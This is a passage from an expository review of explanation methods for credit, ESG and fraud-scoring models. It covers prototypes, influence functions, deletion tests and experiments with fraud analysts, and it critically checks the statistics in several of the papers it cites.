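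Suppose the evaluator sees the 20 most similar borrowers, and 9 of them defaulted. That is 45%, close to the model's 50%, but 20 cases are few. A standard 95% interval for a proportion is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.45, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 66%. The model's score of 0.50 is in this range, but so is 0.30, which could lead to a different decision. An analyst could therefore use the neighbours to identify a score of 0.05 or 0.90 as probably wrong, but not to detect a smaller error. If 90 of the 200 most similar borrowers had defaulted, the interval would narrow to about 38% to 52%. But the extra 180 borrowers would resemble the applicant less, so the narrower interval would describe a group she fits less well.

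The interval is also valid only if the neighbours are a fair sample of people like her, and they are all people the lender approved. If earlier evaluators approved applicants with both warning signs only when something else in the file was reassuring, the neighbours' default rate will be too low for an ordinary applicant with both signs. The rate may also be out of date if the economy has changed.

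The distance formula gives every input equal weight, including those unrelated to repayment. The evaluator can partly check for this by comparing the rows on the screen and judging whether the borrowers are alike in ways that matter for repayment. The software found the neighbours without using the model, so they can't show how the model arrived at 0.50.

### Fewer cases, chosen to differ from one another

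A screen may have room for only five cases, and the five nearest may be almost identical. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, describe a way to choose a small set of examples, called prototypes, that cover different aspects of a case or dataset. For one applicant, their method looks for cases and weights that maximise

Σ wⱼ k(x, yⱼ) − ½ Σ Σ wᵢwⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where x is the applicant, yⱼ is a past case, wⱼ is its weight, which can't be negative, and k is a measure of similarity that, in its common form, equals 1 for identical cases. The first part rewards cases that resemble the applicant. The second penalises cases that resemble each other.

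ProtoDash builds the set one case at a time. At each step it calculates, for every remaining case y,

k(x, y) − Σ wᵢ k(yᵢ, y)

where the sum covers the cases already in the set. It adds the case with the highest result, recalculates all the weights and repeats until it has enough cases.

Suppose three past borrowers, A, B and C, have similarities to the applicant of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50. A and B are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95, while C has a similarity of 0.30 to each of them. ProtoDash picks A first, with a weight of 0.90. It then takes each remaining borrower's similarity to the applicant and subtracts A's weight times that borrower's similarity to A. This gives 0.85 − 0.90 × 0.95 = −0.005 for B and 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.23 for C. ProtoDash therefore adds C, where the nearest-neighbour method would have added B, and changes the weights to about 0.82 for A and 0.25 for C.

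*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents a free IBM toolkit that offers ProtoDash to loan officers. According to the AI Explainability 360 tutorial, an application may deserve rejection for more than one reason, such as too few satisfactory accounts or too much debt. The nearest neighbours might all illustrate the same reason, whereas ProtoDash's prototypes can illustrate several.

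In the demonstration by Arya and colleagues, a loan officer considers an applicant called Robert. The screen shows three earlier customers, James, Danielle and Franklin, with weights of 0.690, 0.114 and 0.108. All three defaulted, and the officer decides to refuse Robert for the time being. But the demonstration describes the three as people whose repayment record matched the model's prediction for Robert. They were therefore certain to be defaulters, and the officer cannot tell from them how often people like Robert default. The weight of 0.690 is not a probability.

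The figures on the screen are more informative than the outcomes. For each input, the toolkit calculates a similarity of exp(−|xⱼ − yⱼ| / σⱼ), which is 1 when the values are identical. Robert and the other three had each had a credit inquiry within the past month. But his external risk estimate, which summarizes other risk markers and is better when higher, was 78, while theirs were 71, 72 and 69. Robert had used 21% of his credit limits and Franklin 85%. An officer comparing the rows might well doubt that these are the right precedents.

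The tutorial relies even less on real outcomes. Its code selects prototypes only from applications that the model put in the same class as the applicant's, then fills the row headed "RiskPerformance", normally the name for the actual outcome, with the model's predictions. For a rejected applicant, all five prototypes are therefore labeled "Bad", even if all five had repaid. The model was right on 73.9% of its training cases, so about a quarter of the labels it would give those cases are wrong.

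Readers can easily overstate what prototypes have in common. The tutorial, for example, concludes that an approved applicant belongs to a group with practically no debt. Four of the five prototypes fit, but the fifth borrower had used 59% of their revolving credit and still owed 72% of their instalment loans. Prototypes let the evaluator check whether the applicant resembles known types of borrower, but they can't be used to estimate a default rate, because the software picks them for variety and, in IBM's version, for agreement with the model.

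### Training cases that moved the score

A past case can also matter because the model learned from it. Arya and colleagues group methods that show influential training cases with those that show similar ones, but the two answer different questions. An influence function estimates how the applicant's score would change if the model had never seen a particular training case. The sure way to find out is to remove the case and train the model again, but doing this for thousands of cases is usually too slow. The estimate is

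change in score ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(c)

where n is the number of training cases, c is the case removed, L(c) is the model's error on it, and f(x) is the applicant's score. The symbol ∇ stands for how fast a quantity changes when the model's internal parameters change. H is the curvature of the average error, which measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold those parameters in place.

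Suppose the lender's model gave a score of 0.50 because 20 of 40 past borrowers with both warning signs defaulted. Its one relevant parameter is that share. If the error is half the squared difference between the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and the share, H is 1, and the formula estimates that removing one defaulter changes the score by −(1 − 0.50)/40 = −0.0125. Retraining without that borrower gives 19/39, or 0.487, a fall of 0.0128. The estimate is very close here but can be much less accurate for large neural networks. The formula does not apply directly to decision trees, because their scores jump instead of changing smoothly.

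Influence functions are most useful for tracing a suspicious score to bad training data. If a clerk had wrongly recorded one of the most influential borrowers as a defaulter, correcting the record might change the scores of many applicants. Finding and fixing such errors is more a job for the people who maintain the model than for an evaluator deciding one application. The most influential cases may also look nothing like the applicant, since an unusual or mislabelled record can change the model a lot. Small influences don't show that a score is right. In the example, removing any one borrower changes the score by little more than 0.01, even if the lender recorded many of the 40 outcomes wrongly.

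### "Predicted to default" and "defaulted"

A lender can also summarise many past cases in one rule. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) call such rules summary-explanations in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. Their rule for one applicant in the FICO data is that the model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people whose external risk estimate is at most 63 and who have used at least 73% of their revolving credit.

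A rule of this kind must be relevant, meaning the applicant fits it and the model gives her the prediction it states. It must also be globally consistent, meaning no one in the dataset who fits the rule has the opposite prediction. Among the rules that meet both requirements, Chen and colleagues prefer those with few conditions and high support, which is the number of people who fit the rule. Their program first finds the fewest conditions a qualifying rule can have, then looks for the rule of that length with the most support. If the support is below a threshold set by the user, the program allows more conditions, one at a time.

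Longer rules can cover more people because the program has more combinations to choose from. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier test on the FICO data in which the shortest rules had 2.9 conditions on average. Even when the program chose the best-supported rule of that length, 4.7% of applicants had a rule that fit fewer than ten people. Allowing two extra conditions reduced this share to 0.2% and raised the average length to 4.4.

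Global consistency removes the problem of the two people with short credit histories. The evaluator can check that the model treats this applicant like everyone else who fits the rule, and an applicant who complains can't point to an exception in the data. But global consistency guarantees only that the summary matches the model's predictions. Rudin and Shaposhnik note that a summary about short credit histories could be true even if the model didn't use their length, because other inputs might produce the same pattern, so they avoid calling the summaries simply "explanations".

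The bigger danger is that a reader mistakes 700 predictions for 700 defaults. In the invented example, suppose the lender treats any score of 0.40 or more as a predicted default, and all 20 of the applicant's nearest neighbours also have both warning signs. The model gives everyone with both signs a score of 0.50, so "all 20 similar applicants were predicted to default" would be true even if none of them had defaulted. That sounds much stronger than "9 of 20 similar applicants defaulted", but it only repeats the same score 20 times, and only the outcomes could show that the score is wrong.

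Chen and colleagues include the outcomes of past cases in a separate table. Their software takes the past cases that fit the applicant's rule, ranks them by how many features they share with her, and shows the top five. A feature counts as shared if both values fall in the same range, so external risk estimates of 73 and 75 match, but 75 and 76 don't. In the published example, the model predicted "bad" for all five cases, but one had repaid, so an evaluator who reads both columns can see that the model was wrong about a very similar borrower.

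Even this table favours the model's prediction. Every case in it fits the rule, so it can't include a borrower who resembled the applicant but had the opposite prediction. Such borrowers would be especially useful to an evaluator checking whether the score might be wrong. It would fix this to drop the rule and show the nearest neighbours with their outcomes, whatever the model predicted for them.

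### A model that needs no separate explanation

All these methods work around a model that is too complicated to read. Chen and colleagues argue that lenders often don't need such a model. They describe messages a credit agency might send to a consumer, one praising low credit use and another warning that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. The consumer can't tell whether to open more accounts. The formula behind the score would show them, but the agency keeps it secret.

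Their alternative sorts the 23 inputs in the FICO data into ten groups, such as past delinquency and length of credit history. Each group k gets its own small scorecard, and a second layer combines the results:

rₖ = σ( bₖ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) ) and r = σ( b + Σ αₖrₖ )

Here fⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points for the applicant's value of input j, and the first sum covers the inputs in group k. The constants bₖ and b set the starting levels, and αₖ is the weight of group k, which can't be negative. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a total into a probability, so rₖ is the risk of default estimated from group k alone, and r is the final risk.

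The points come from a table in which an external risk estimate of 33 adds 1.799 points, one of 73 adds 0.269, and one above 81 subtracts 1.094. Chen and colleagues also constrain the model so that a better estimate never increases the predicted risk. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the largest terms in the second layer are 1.973 for delinquency and 1.947 for length of credit history. These are the actual terms of the sum, so there is no need to estimate them with SHAP or LIME or to test whether they are faithful to the model.

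On the FICO data, Chen and colleagues' model showed no sign of the lower accuracy that critics usually expect from simple models. It was right in 73.8% of cases, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, 73.1% for the best neural network and 69.7% for a random forest. The lead over XGBoost is small enough to be due to chance.

In two other comparisons, readable models scored about as well as less readable ones. In IBM's tutorial, a readable model built mostly from simple rules scored 72.6% on the same data and a neural network scored 72.2%. The model in *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023), which converts into sets of weighted rules, scored 0.865, 0.655 and 0.923 on three performance measures, against 0.865, 0.656 and 0.926 for XGBoost.

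A model can still be too simple. The tutorial also includes one that rejects anyone whose external risk estimate is at most 75, or at most 72 if the applicant has more than 17 satisfactory accounts. It was right 69.7% of the time. An evaluator can apply it from memory, but it ignores most of the credit file and gives only a yes or no, so it can't separate a borderline applicant from one who falls far short. The more accurate rule-based model has 36 terms, which an evaluator could read but probably wouldn't read for each application.

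The argument is also weaker for text. Ramon and colleagues note that even a weighted sum becomes unreadable with thousands of inputs, and they cite a study of 41 datasets on people's behaviour in which many inputs contributed to the predictions. In one well-known dataset, people had "liked" an average of 170 Facebook pages out of 55,814, so most people would have liked none of the pages on a list of the most important ones. A classifier that reads company reports has much the same problem, and its users will probably still need passages or another kind of selection.

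For a lender with a few dozen well-understood inputs, though, a readable model is the better starting point. The evaluator can follow the whole calculation, spot an implausible input and see exactly how correcting it would change the score. Past cases with their real outcomes would still be worth adding, because Chen and colleagues' model was wrong about roughly one applicant in four, and its calculation is just as easy to follow for those applicants as for the rest.

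## Tests of whether the evidence matches what produced the score

A passage can look like the reason for a score without having affected it. Researchers can check for this computationally, without analysts, and the usual tests are simple enough for a firm to run before it displays any evidence.

### Deleting the evidence, keeping only the evidence, checking the facts

A deletion test works like the search for influential passages, except that the researcher removes all the cited evidence at once. The resulting fall in the score is the deletion drop. In a keep-only test, the researcher removes everything else and sees whether the score holds. With f(D) again standing for the probability of the predicted class given the full text, and E for the cited evidence, this test measures

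keep-only drop = f(D) − f(E)

Faithful evidence should have a large deletion drop and a small keep-only drop. For the invented turbine maker, the two sentences about turbine sales had a deletion drop of 0.40. If those sentences alone gave a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the full text, their keep-only drop would be 0.05 and they would pass both tests. The slogan about climate action would fail the deletion test.

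The deletion and keep-only tests can disagree. If two sentences state the same fact about sales, either might pass the keep-only test on its own but would fail the deletion test, because the other repeats the fact. A researcher should therefore run both tests. Comparing the cited evidence with random passages of the same length also helps, since deleting any ten sentences may move the score a little.

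A source check compares each stated fact with the document it supposedly came from. This shows whether the evidence is true, but not whether it affected the score.

*Explainable Natural Language Processing for Corporate Sustainability Analysis* points out that faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. Researchers can instead generate artificial data from a rule they wrote, so that they know which inputs matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares feature attribution methods on such data and on real datasets, including one on credit, and finds that no method is best in every case. A good result on artificial data is only partly reassuring, because a model may learn a different rule from the one that generated the data.

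### Attention weights in a model of share price risk

*Explainable Risk Classification in Financial Reports* (Tan and Kok, 2023) presents FinBERT-XRC, a classifier that predicts whether an American company's share price will be unusually volatile over roughly the following year. It reads the section of the company's annual report to the securities regulator in which managers discuss the year's results.

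Tan and Kok used an existing collection that sorts companies into five levels of volatility. They kept only the highest and lowest levels, with about one risky company for every three non-risky ones. For each test year from 2008 to 2013, they trained the model on about 5,000 reports from the previous five years and tested it on about 1,000. Its F1 score ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and averaged 0.76, compared with 0.64 for an earlier explainable model and 0.48 for a simple method based on word counts. Labelling every company risky would give about 0.40. The gains are clear, but the test leaves out the companies in the middle, which an analyst would find hardest to classify.

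FinBERT-XRC explains its predictions with attention weights, numbers that determine how much each part of a text counts when the model combines the parts. For sentences, the model calculates

d = Σ αₛhₛ

where hₛ is a list of numbers representing sentence s, αₛ is its attention weight, and d represents the whole document. The weights sum to 1. Users see explanations at three levels: the words that receive the most attention within a sentence, the sentences with the highest weights, and a word cloud of the prominent words in a whole year's reports.

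Tan and Kok judged these explanations by reading examples. In their example of a risky company, three of the five sentences with the highest attention weights report losses or falling sales, while the other two merely describe how the company earns its fees. Four of the five have a weight of 0.05715 and the last has 0.05714, so their order means almost nothing. Since all the weights sum to 1 and none is higher than these, the attention must be spread over at least 18 sentences, and the top five hold only 29% of it.

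An attention weight also doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the score. The model's last step is a sum of the numbers in d, weighted by w, so sentence s adds αₛ(w·hₛ) to the total behind the score. If two sentences each have an attention weight of 0.057, one with w·hₛ = 4 adds 0.23 to the total and one with w·hₛ = −4 subtracts 0.23. The list would show both as equally important reasons for a high risk, although the second lowered it.

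Tan and Kok prefer attention to LIME and SHAP because attention comes directly from the model, whereas LIME and SHAP have to feed it garbled text with words missing. This is a fair objection to deleting single words. But *TRACE* (2026), a paper on governing explanations in working systems, cites Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights do not reliably match the importance of the inputs. Attention weights therefore need testing like any other explanation.

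The only evidence for the word clouds is a single case. The name AMCON stands out in the 2001 cloud, and the company's share price fell from $60 to $20 between 2000 and 2001. But a company's name is not a reason for a risk score, and a classifier that relies on names has learned something that won't help with new companies.

As future work, Tan and Kok suggest asking experts to mark the sentences that a good explanation should include. This would show whether the explanations are relevant, but not which sentences the model used. A deletion test could show that by removing the top five sentences from each report, then five random ones instead, and comparing how far the score moves in each case.

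### Language models that explain their own classifications

A language model can also classify a case and explain the classification in writing. Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, tested this at American Express with three small models and 100 cases from a well-known German credit dataset, 50 from each class. The models received no worked examples. The researchers annotated every explanation for two kinds of fault.

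An explanation failed on factuality if any sentence was factually wrong. It failed on what the study calls "causality" if its reasoning contradicted itself, for example by presenting a bad feature of the application as a reason for a good classification. This criterion measures logical consistency, not what caused the classification.

| Model | Explanations with a factual error | Explanations with contradictory reasoning |
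|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5-3.8B | 24% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24% | 52% |

A loan evaluator could hardly use explanations that contradict themselves more than half the time. Yuan and colleagues chose small models because they had limited computing power, and larger models may do much better.

The published statistics don't support the study's main claim, which is that both kinds of fault are related to whether the classification was right, factual errors more strongly. If the claim is right, an evaluator could treat a factual error as a warning that the score is wrong. Yuan and colleagues report a chi-squared test for each model and class, with 50 cases in each. The chi-squared value for a relationship between two yes-or-no properties can't exceed the number of cases, but eight of the 12 reported values are above 50, and one is 96.24.

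The values and their significance levels fit a different test, which asks whether all four combinations of right or wrong classification and faulty or sound explanation are equally common. That test gives a high value whenever one combination is rare, even if the two properties are unrelated. For Llama's positive cases, 8 of the 50 explanations had a factual error. Suppose the classification was right in 4 of those 8 cases and in 22 of the other 42, so that errors of fact reveal almost nothing about errors of classification. With 12.5 cases expected in each combination, the test gives

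(22² + 20² + 4² + 4²) / 12.5 − 50 = 23.28

which is exactly the published value. The only other way to reach it is to split the 42 cases evenly and the 8 cases five to three, which is also close to no relationship. Yuan and colleagues have released their annotations, so anyone could run the right test.

A language model can produce a true and consistent explanation for a classification that depended on something else, so even a sound result would not show that the explanation is faithful. To test this, a researcher could remove the fact that the explanation cites, such as the applicant's lack of savings, and ask the model to classify the case again.

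### Page numbers and the score in ESGLens

*ESGLens* (Yang and Chen, 2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about a company's sustainability report, gives a page number for each answer and predicts the company's ESG score. The software splits the report into chunks and finds the 20 that best match each question. ChatGPT turns these into short statements with page numbers. The software then converts the statements into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents their content, and a neural network predicts the score from those numbers.

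Yang and Chen used about 300 reports for 2022 and treated scores from the data company LSEG as correct. The predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with LSEG's scores, so they accounted for about 23% of the variation. This result is modest, but the system covers only environmental topics, while LSEG also scores social matters and governance.

To check the page numbers, Yang and Chen asked for the total energy consumption of the chipmaker TSMC and compared the ten statements they got with the report. Eight matched. The other two, on renewable energy and electricity use, were near copies of examples in the instructions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had given them page numbers as if they came from the report, so a page number is useful only if someone checks the page.

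The count of eight is also generous. Yang and Chen criticise two of the statements they mark as correct, one because it doesn't separate planned measures from completed ones and the other because it is about water. None of the ten statements answers the question correctly. A paragraph that Yang and Chen quote from the report puts TSMC's consumption at 24,700 gigawatt-hours, but the only statement that gives a total is invented, and its figure of "500 GW" measures power rather than energy. Ten statements from one report are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they do show how such a system can fail.

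The same problem probably affects the scores. The scoring instructions include an example of a company that aims to cut carbon emissions by 30% by 2025. This target appears six times in the paper's tables of extracted facts, including as the answer to questions about water use, raw materials and biodiversity policy.

An analyst can trace each statement to the page it is supposed to come from, but nothing yet shows which statements affected the score. The neural network receives one list of numbers for all the statements together, and those numbers may reflect the statements' tone or the company's industry as much as any particular fact. The choice of embedding also matters a great deal, since the correlation fell to 0.16 and 0.17 when two other language models replaced ChatGPT's embedding.

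A deletion test would be easy to add. The researcher would remove one statement, recompute the embedding and measure how much the predicted score changed. An invented statement might well pass this test, since it could raise the score as much as a true one. A system like ESGLens therefore needs both a deletion test and a check of each statement against its source.

### Scores that depend on other companies' reports

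More accurate systems can be harder to explain. ESGPred, the system in *A Modular Framework for ESG Prediction through Domain-Specific Language Modeling*, sorts companies into four classes based on LSEG's scores. Its developers used 5,266 reports from 2,134 companies and put all of each company's reports in either the training set or the test set. The best of 12 main designs was right 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a language model that used only the text and about 50% for always choosing the most common class. The weakest design reached 76%. Because 85% is the best of 12 results, it may slightly overstate the system's accuracy.

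ESGPred improves on predictions from text alone by using similar companies. It links companies whose descriptions share enough terms, such as products and places, and combines the embedding of each company's report with those of its neighbours. Accuracy rises most for governance, from 57% to 79%.

A company's own report can't fully explain its ESGPred score, which might change because a competitor published a better report or because a new description created a link between two companies. A complete deletion test would therefore have to remove neighbours and links as well as passages. Single passages may also have little effect, because ESGPred averages the embeddings of all the chunks in a report. In a report with 200 chunks, each one makes up half a percent of the average. The developers leave methods for identifying the most influential links to future work and say that the system should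 support analysts' judgement, not replace it.

### An algorithm in the analyst's place

Simulated-user tests check whether the evidence contains information that could improve a decision. The researcher trains an algorithm to make the analyst's decision from the same information the analyst would see. If the algorithm does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation may not be worth testing on people.

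In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest to make decisions on payments from the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues. For each transaction, the model received the 112 data fields, the fraud score and an attribution listing the six most important fields. They trained it on 1,000 transactions, tested it on 500 others and measured its performance by percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

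| Shown with the fraud score | Regret with all transaction data | Regret without the transaction data |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.097 | not tested |
| TreeInterpreter | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| TreeSHAP (SHAP for decision trees) | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.103 | 0.152 |

The differences in the middle column are small compared with their uncertainty. The 90% interval for the no-explanation condition runs from 0.047 to 0.127 and includes all three other results. Martin and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations beat the score alone, which was also the outcome with real analysts.

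This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because two tests that find no difference will agree even if one of them couldn't have detected one. A better trial would be to take an explanation that clearly helped people and check whether the simulation also showed a benefit. The simulation was also poor at imitating individual decisions. Martin and colleagues measured how well it predicted which payments an analyst would call fraudulent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.68 and 0.73, about the same as the original fraud score.

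There is also reason to expect small gains, because an attribution is calculated from the transaction and the model and can't add facts about the transaction. It can only make patterns easier to find, and the patterns that are easy for an algorithm to find may differ from those that are easy for a person. Similar past cases with their real outcomes do add facts, so tests with simulated users might be more informative for explanations that show such cases.

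In the right-hand column, six fields and their contributions from TreeInterpreter served the algorithm as well as all 112 fields did. With LIME, regret rose by half, perhaps because its lists were repetitive, drawing on only 31 different fields across all the transactions, compared with 104 for TreeInterpreter. A short list could save time for an analyst who has a minute per payment, but Martin and colleagues would want a test with people first. The analysts they interviewed considered nearly all fields somewhat important when a payment was legitimate.

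### When an attribution looks wrong

An explanation of a score may break a known rule. For example, LIME may show a higher income increasing an applicant's risk of default, when everyone agrees that it should never do so. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proves that a conflict of this kind establishes only that the model is inaccurate somewhere, not that it is wrong about this applicant.

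Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and her true risk is 0.20. The model correctly gives her 0.20, but it would give her 0.26, which is too high, if she earned $45,000. LIME tests incomes near hers and shows that income raises her predicted risk, which conflicts with the expectation that higher income lowers risk. An evaluator who overrode the score for that reason would change a correct score. The conflict is still worth reporting to the people who maintain the model, because applicants who earn $45,000 may be getting wrong scores.

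Two models can also reach the same score for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared tree-based models with linear ones, which add up weighted inputs, and found systematically different attributions even when the predictions were identical. This held for both SHAP and LIME on every dataset in the study. An evaluator might therefore distrust a score because the list of reasons looks odd but accept the same score from another model with a more familiar list, even though each list could be faithful to its own model.

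*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far people can contest an algorithm's decision using counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision. Such an explanation can be correct without revealing the error that matters. For example, a lender's software might correctly report that an applicant would have got the loan with $3,000 less card debt, when the real mistake was that a clerk left a digit off her income.

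A firm can use deletion tests to decide how to label its evidence. If removing a passage changes the score, the screen can present that passage as a reason for the score. Otherwise, the passage should appear only as related text. Related text may still be more useful than the reasons, because a company's revenue from coal can show that a score is wrong even if the classifier did not use it. A faithful explanation of a wrong score accurately lists bad reasons, which helps only if the analyst recognises them as bad.

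## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

An explanation can pass a deletion test without being useful to the person reading it. Two linked experiments tested usefulness directly by having three professional fraud analysts review real payments with and without explanations. Jesus and colleagues ran the first. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who posted their study in 2022 and published it in 2024, ran the second with the same analysts, the same online merchant and the same random forest, which the merchant was using to score its payments. Both experiments tested the feature attribution methods LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. In the first, the analysts did worse when they saw the score, and explanations seemed to partly reverse the decline. In the second, the score made them faster, but explanations slowed them down again.

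### The first experiment, with half the payments fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues sampled payments from the merchant's review band in November 2019 so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the score added, and finally, for each explainer, 300 with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the fraud score and in green if they lowered it. The layout was the same for all three explainers, so differences in appearance could not influence the result.

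| Shown to the analyst | Right decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Mean time | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | -0.02 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

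Analysts who saw only the data and the score did hardly better than chance, since someone who tossed a coin or approved every payment would have been right about half the time. Analysts in every condition approved most payments and missed most frauds.

Jesus and colleagues used a 10% significance level, looser than the usual 5%. The fall in accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0% had a p-value of 0.08, so it was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The evidence that the score saved time was stronger (p < 0.01).

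Analysts were right 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points more often with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of this size. Pooling the three explainers and treating the decisions as independent gives a gain of about seven points (p ≈ 0.06). This is suggestive, but the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance, and decisions by only three people are not really independent.

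The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It falls sharply to -0.02, but it is based only on the payments that all three analysts reviewed, about an eighth of each sample. Jesus and colleagues suggest that this set was too small.

The explainers often disagreed about which inputs mattered. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of their listed inputs in common, or between one and two of the six. LIME listed the same input for 89.7% of payments. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two explainers for helping them decide faster, and they were slower with it than with TreeInterpreter. Accuracy was similar with all three, which would be surprising if the content of the lists was guiding the decisions.

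### What a wrong decision costs the merchant

Accuracy treats a missed $2,000 fraud and a blocked $20 purchase as equal mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost, which in simplified notation is

regret = [ (β + δλ)B + aM ] / [ (1 + λ)H ]

where B is the value of honest purchases that analysts wrongly blocked, M is the value of frauds they wrongly approved, and H is the value of all honest purchases. The other symbols stand for the merchant's costs, which the researchers estimated from data and from conversations with the analysts: β = 0.5 for the chance of losing the sale, δ = 0.1 for the chance of losing the customer, λ = 3 for the customer's future worth as a multiple of the purchase, and a = 3 for the loss on each dollar of approved fraud.

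An honest $100 sale is therefore worth $400 to the merchant, $100 now and $300 later. Blocking it costs $80 on average, made up of $50 from the chance of losing the sale and $30 from the chance of losing the customer. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. Suppose an analyst reviews nine honest purchases and one fraud, each worth $100, and blocks one honest purchase and approves the fraud. The regret is (80 + 300) / (9 × 400), or 10.6%.

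The paper gives the fraud parameter as -3. A negative sign is correct for counting revenue, which an approved fraud reduces, but the published formula adds up losses, so the value has to be +3. We can check which value the researchers used with counts from Martin and colleagues. In the TreeInterpreter condition, analysts approved 44 frauds and blocked 51 of 424 honest purchases. If all purchases had the same value, regret would be (51 × 0.8 + 44 × 3) / (424 × 4), or 10.2%, close to the published 10.0%. With -3, it would be -5.4%, meaning that approving frauds earned the merchant money. The mistake is therefore in the printed parameter, not the results.

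Given these costs, blocking a payment is worthwhile for the merchant when 3p is greater than 0.8(1 - p), where p is the probability of fraud. The analyst should therefore block any payment with more than about a 21% chance of being fraudulent, whereas the cutoff for maximizing accuracy would be 50%.

### The second experiment, at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual fraud rate of about 15% and used 500 payments for each condition. Analysts could escalate payments to a senior colleague, as in their normal work, and the researchers assumed that this colleague would always be right but would take ten minutes. They also added two placebo conditions, in which the listed inputs were either random or irrelevant.

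The last column below is a rough estimate of the analysts' own time, calculated by subtracting the ten minutes for each escalation from the published averages. This assumes that the averages include those minutes.

| Shown to the analyst | Regret | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Escalated | Mean time | Without escalation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 43.8 s |
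| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38.1 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48.1 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 48.8 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42.1 s |
| Random inputs | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49.1 s |
| Irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 52.6 s |

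The score cut the mean time by almost 28 seconds, from 79.2 to 51.3. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, so the saving depends heavily on the assumption that a senior review takes ten minutes. If a review took five minutes, the score would save about 17 seconds.

Analysts with the score were also right more often (82.2% of the time against 76.6%, p = 0.03), but regret hardly changed. They blocked fewer honest customers, a mistake that costs less than missing a fraud, and caught about the same share of frauds. Accuracy is a poor guide here because someone who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would have a regret of about 13% if all purchases had the same value.

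Explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer to decide with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). Both delays remained significant after the researchers accounted for differences among analysts and in payment value.

The analysts nevertheless felt more confident. They gave the highest confidence rating to 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score. Adding explanations raised the share by more than ten percentage points. The analysts were also more likely to say they had enough information.

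LIME's high regret is weak evidence that it is worse than the others, because each condition used different payments. Martin and colleagues calculated the regret from deciding the same payments by the model's score alone. It was 16.4% for the LIME payments, 10.2% for the TreeInterpreter payments and 10.9% for the TreeSHAP payments. The LIME payments were apparently harder, and the analysts' regret on them was 11.6%, well below the model's.

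The same comparison suggests that analysts improve on the model. For the payments shown with only the data and score, regret was 13.3% for the model and 9.2% for the analysts (the published figure for the analysts is 8.9%). The uncertainty intervals overlap, so this advantage could be due to chance.

### Explanations with random and irrelevant inputs

The two placebo conditions tested whether an explanation might help simply by making an analyst slow down and look again, regardless of its content. One listed inputs chosen at random. The other listed details irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

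Placebo explanations, which replaced the real attributions with noise, led to about the same regret as real ones. If the attributions had been helping analysts spot fraud, the noise should have made their decisions worse. The real explanations showed no benefit over the score alone, so there was no improvement whose cause the placebos could help identify. The comparison mainly adds evidence that the analysts weren't using the contents of the lists in a way that improved their decisions.

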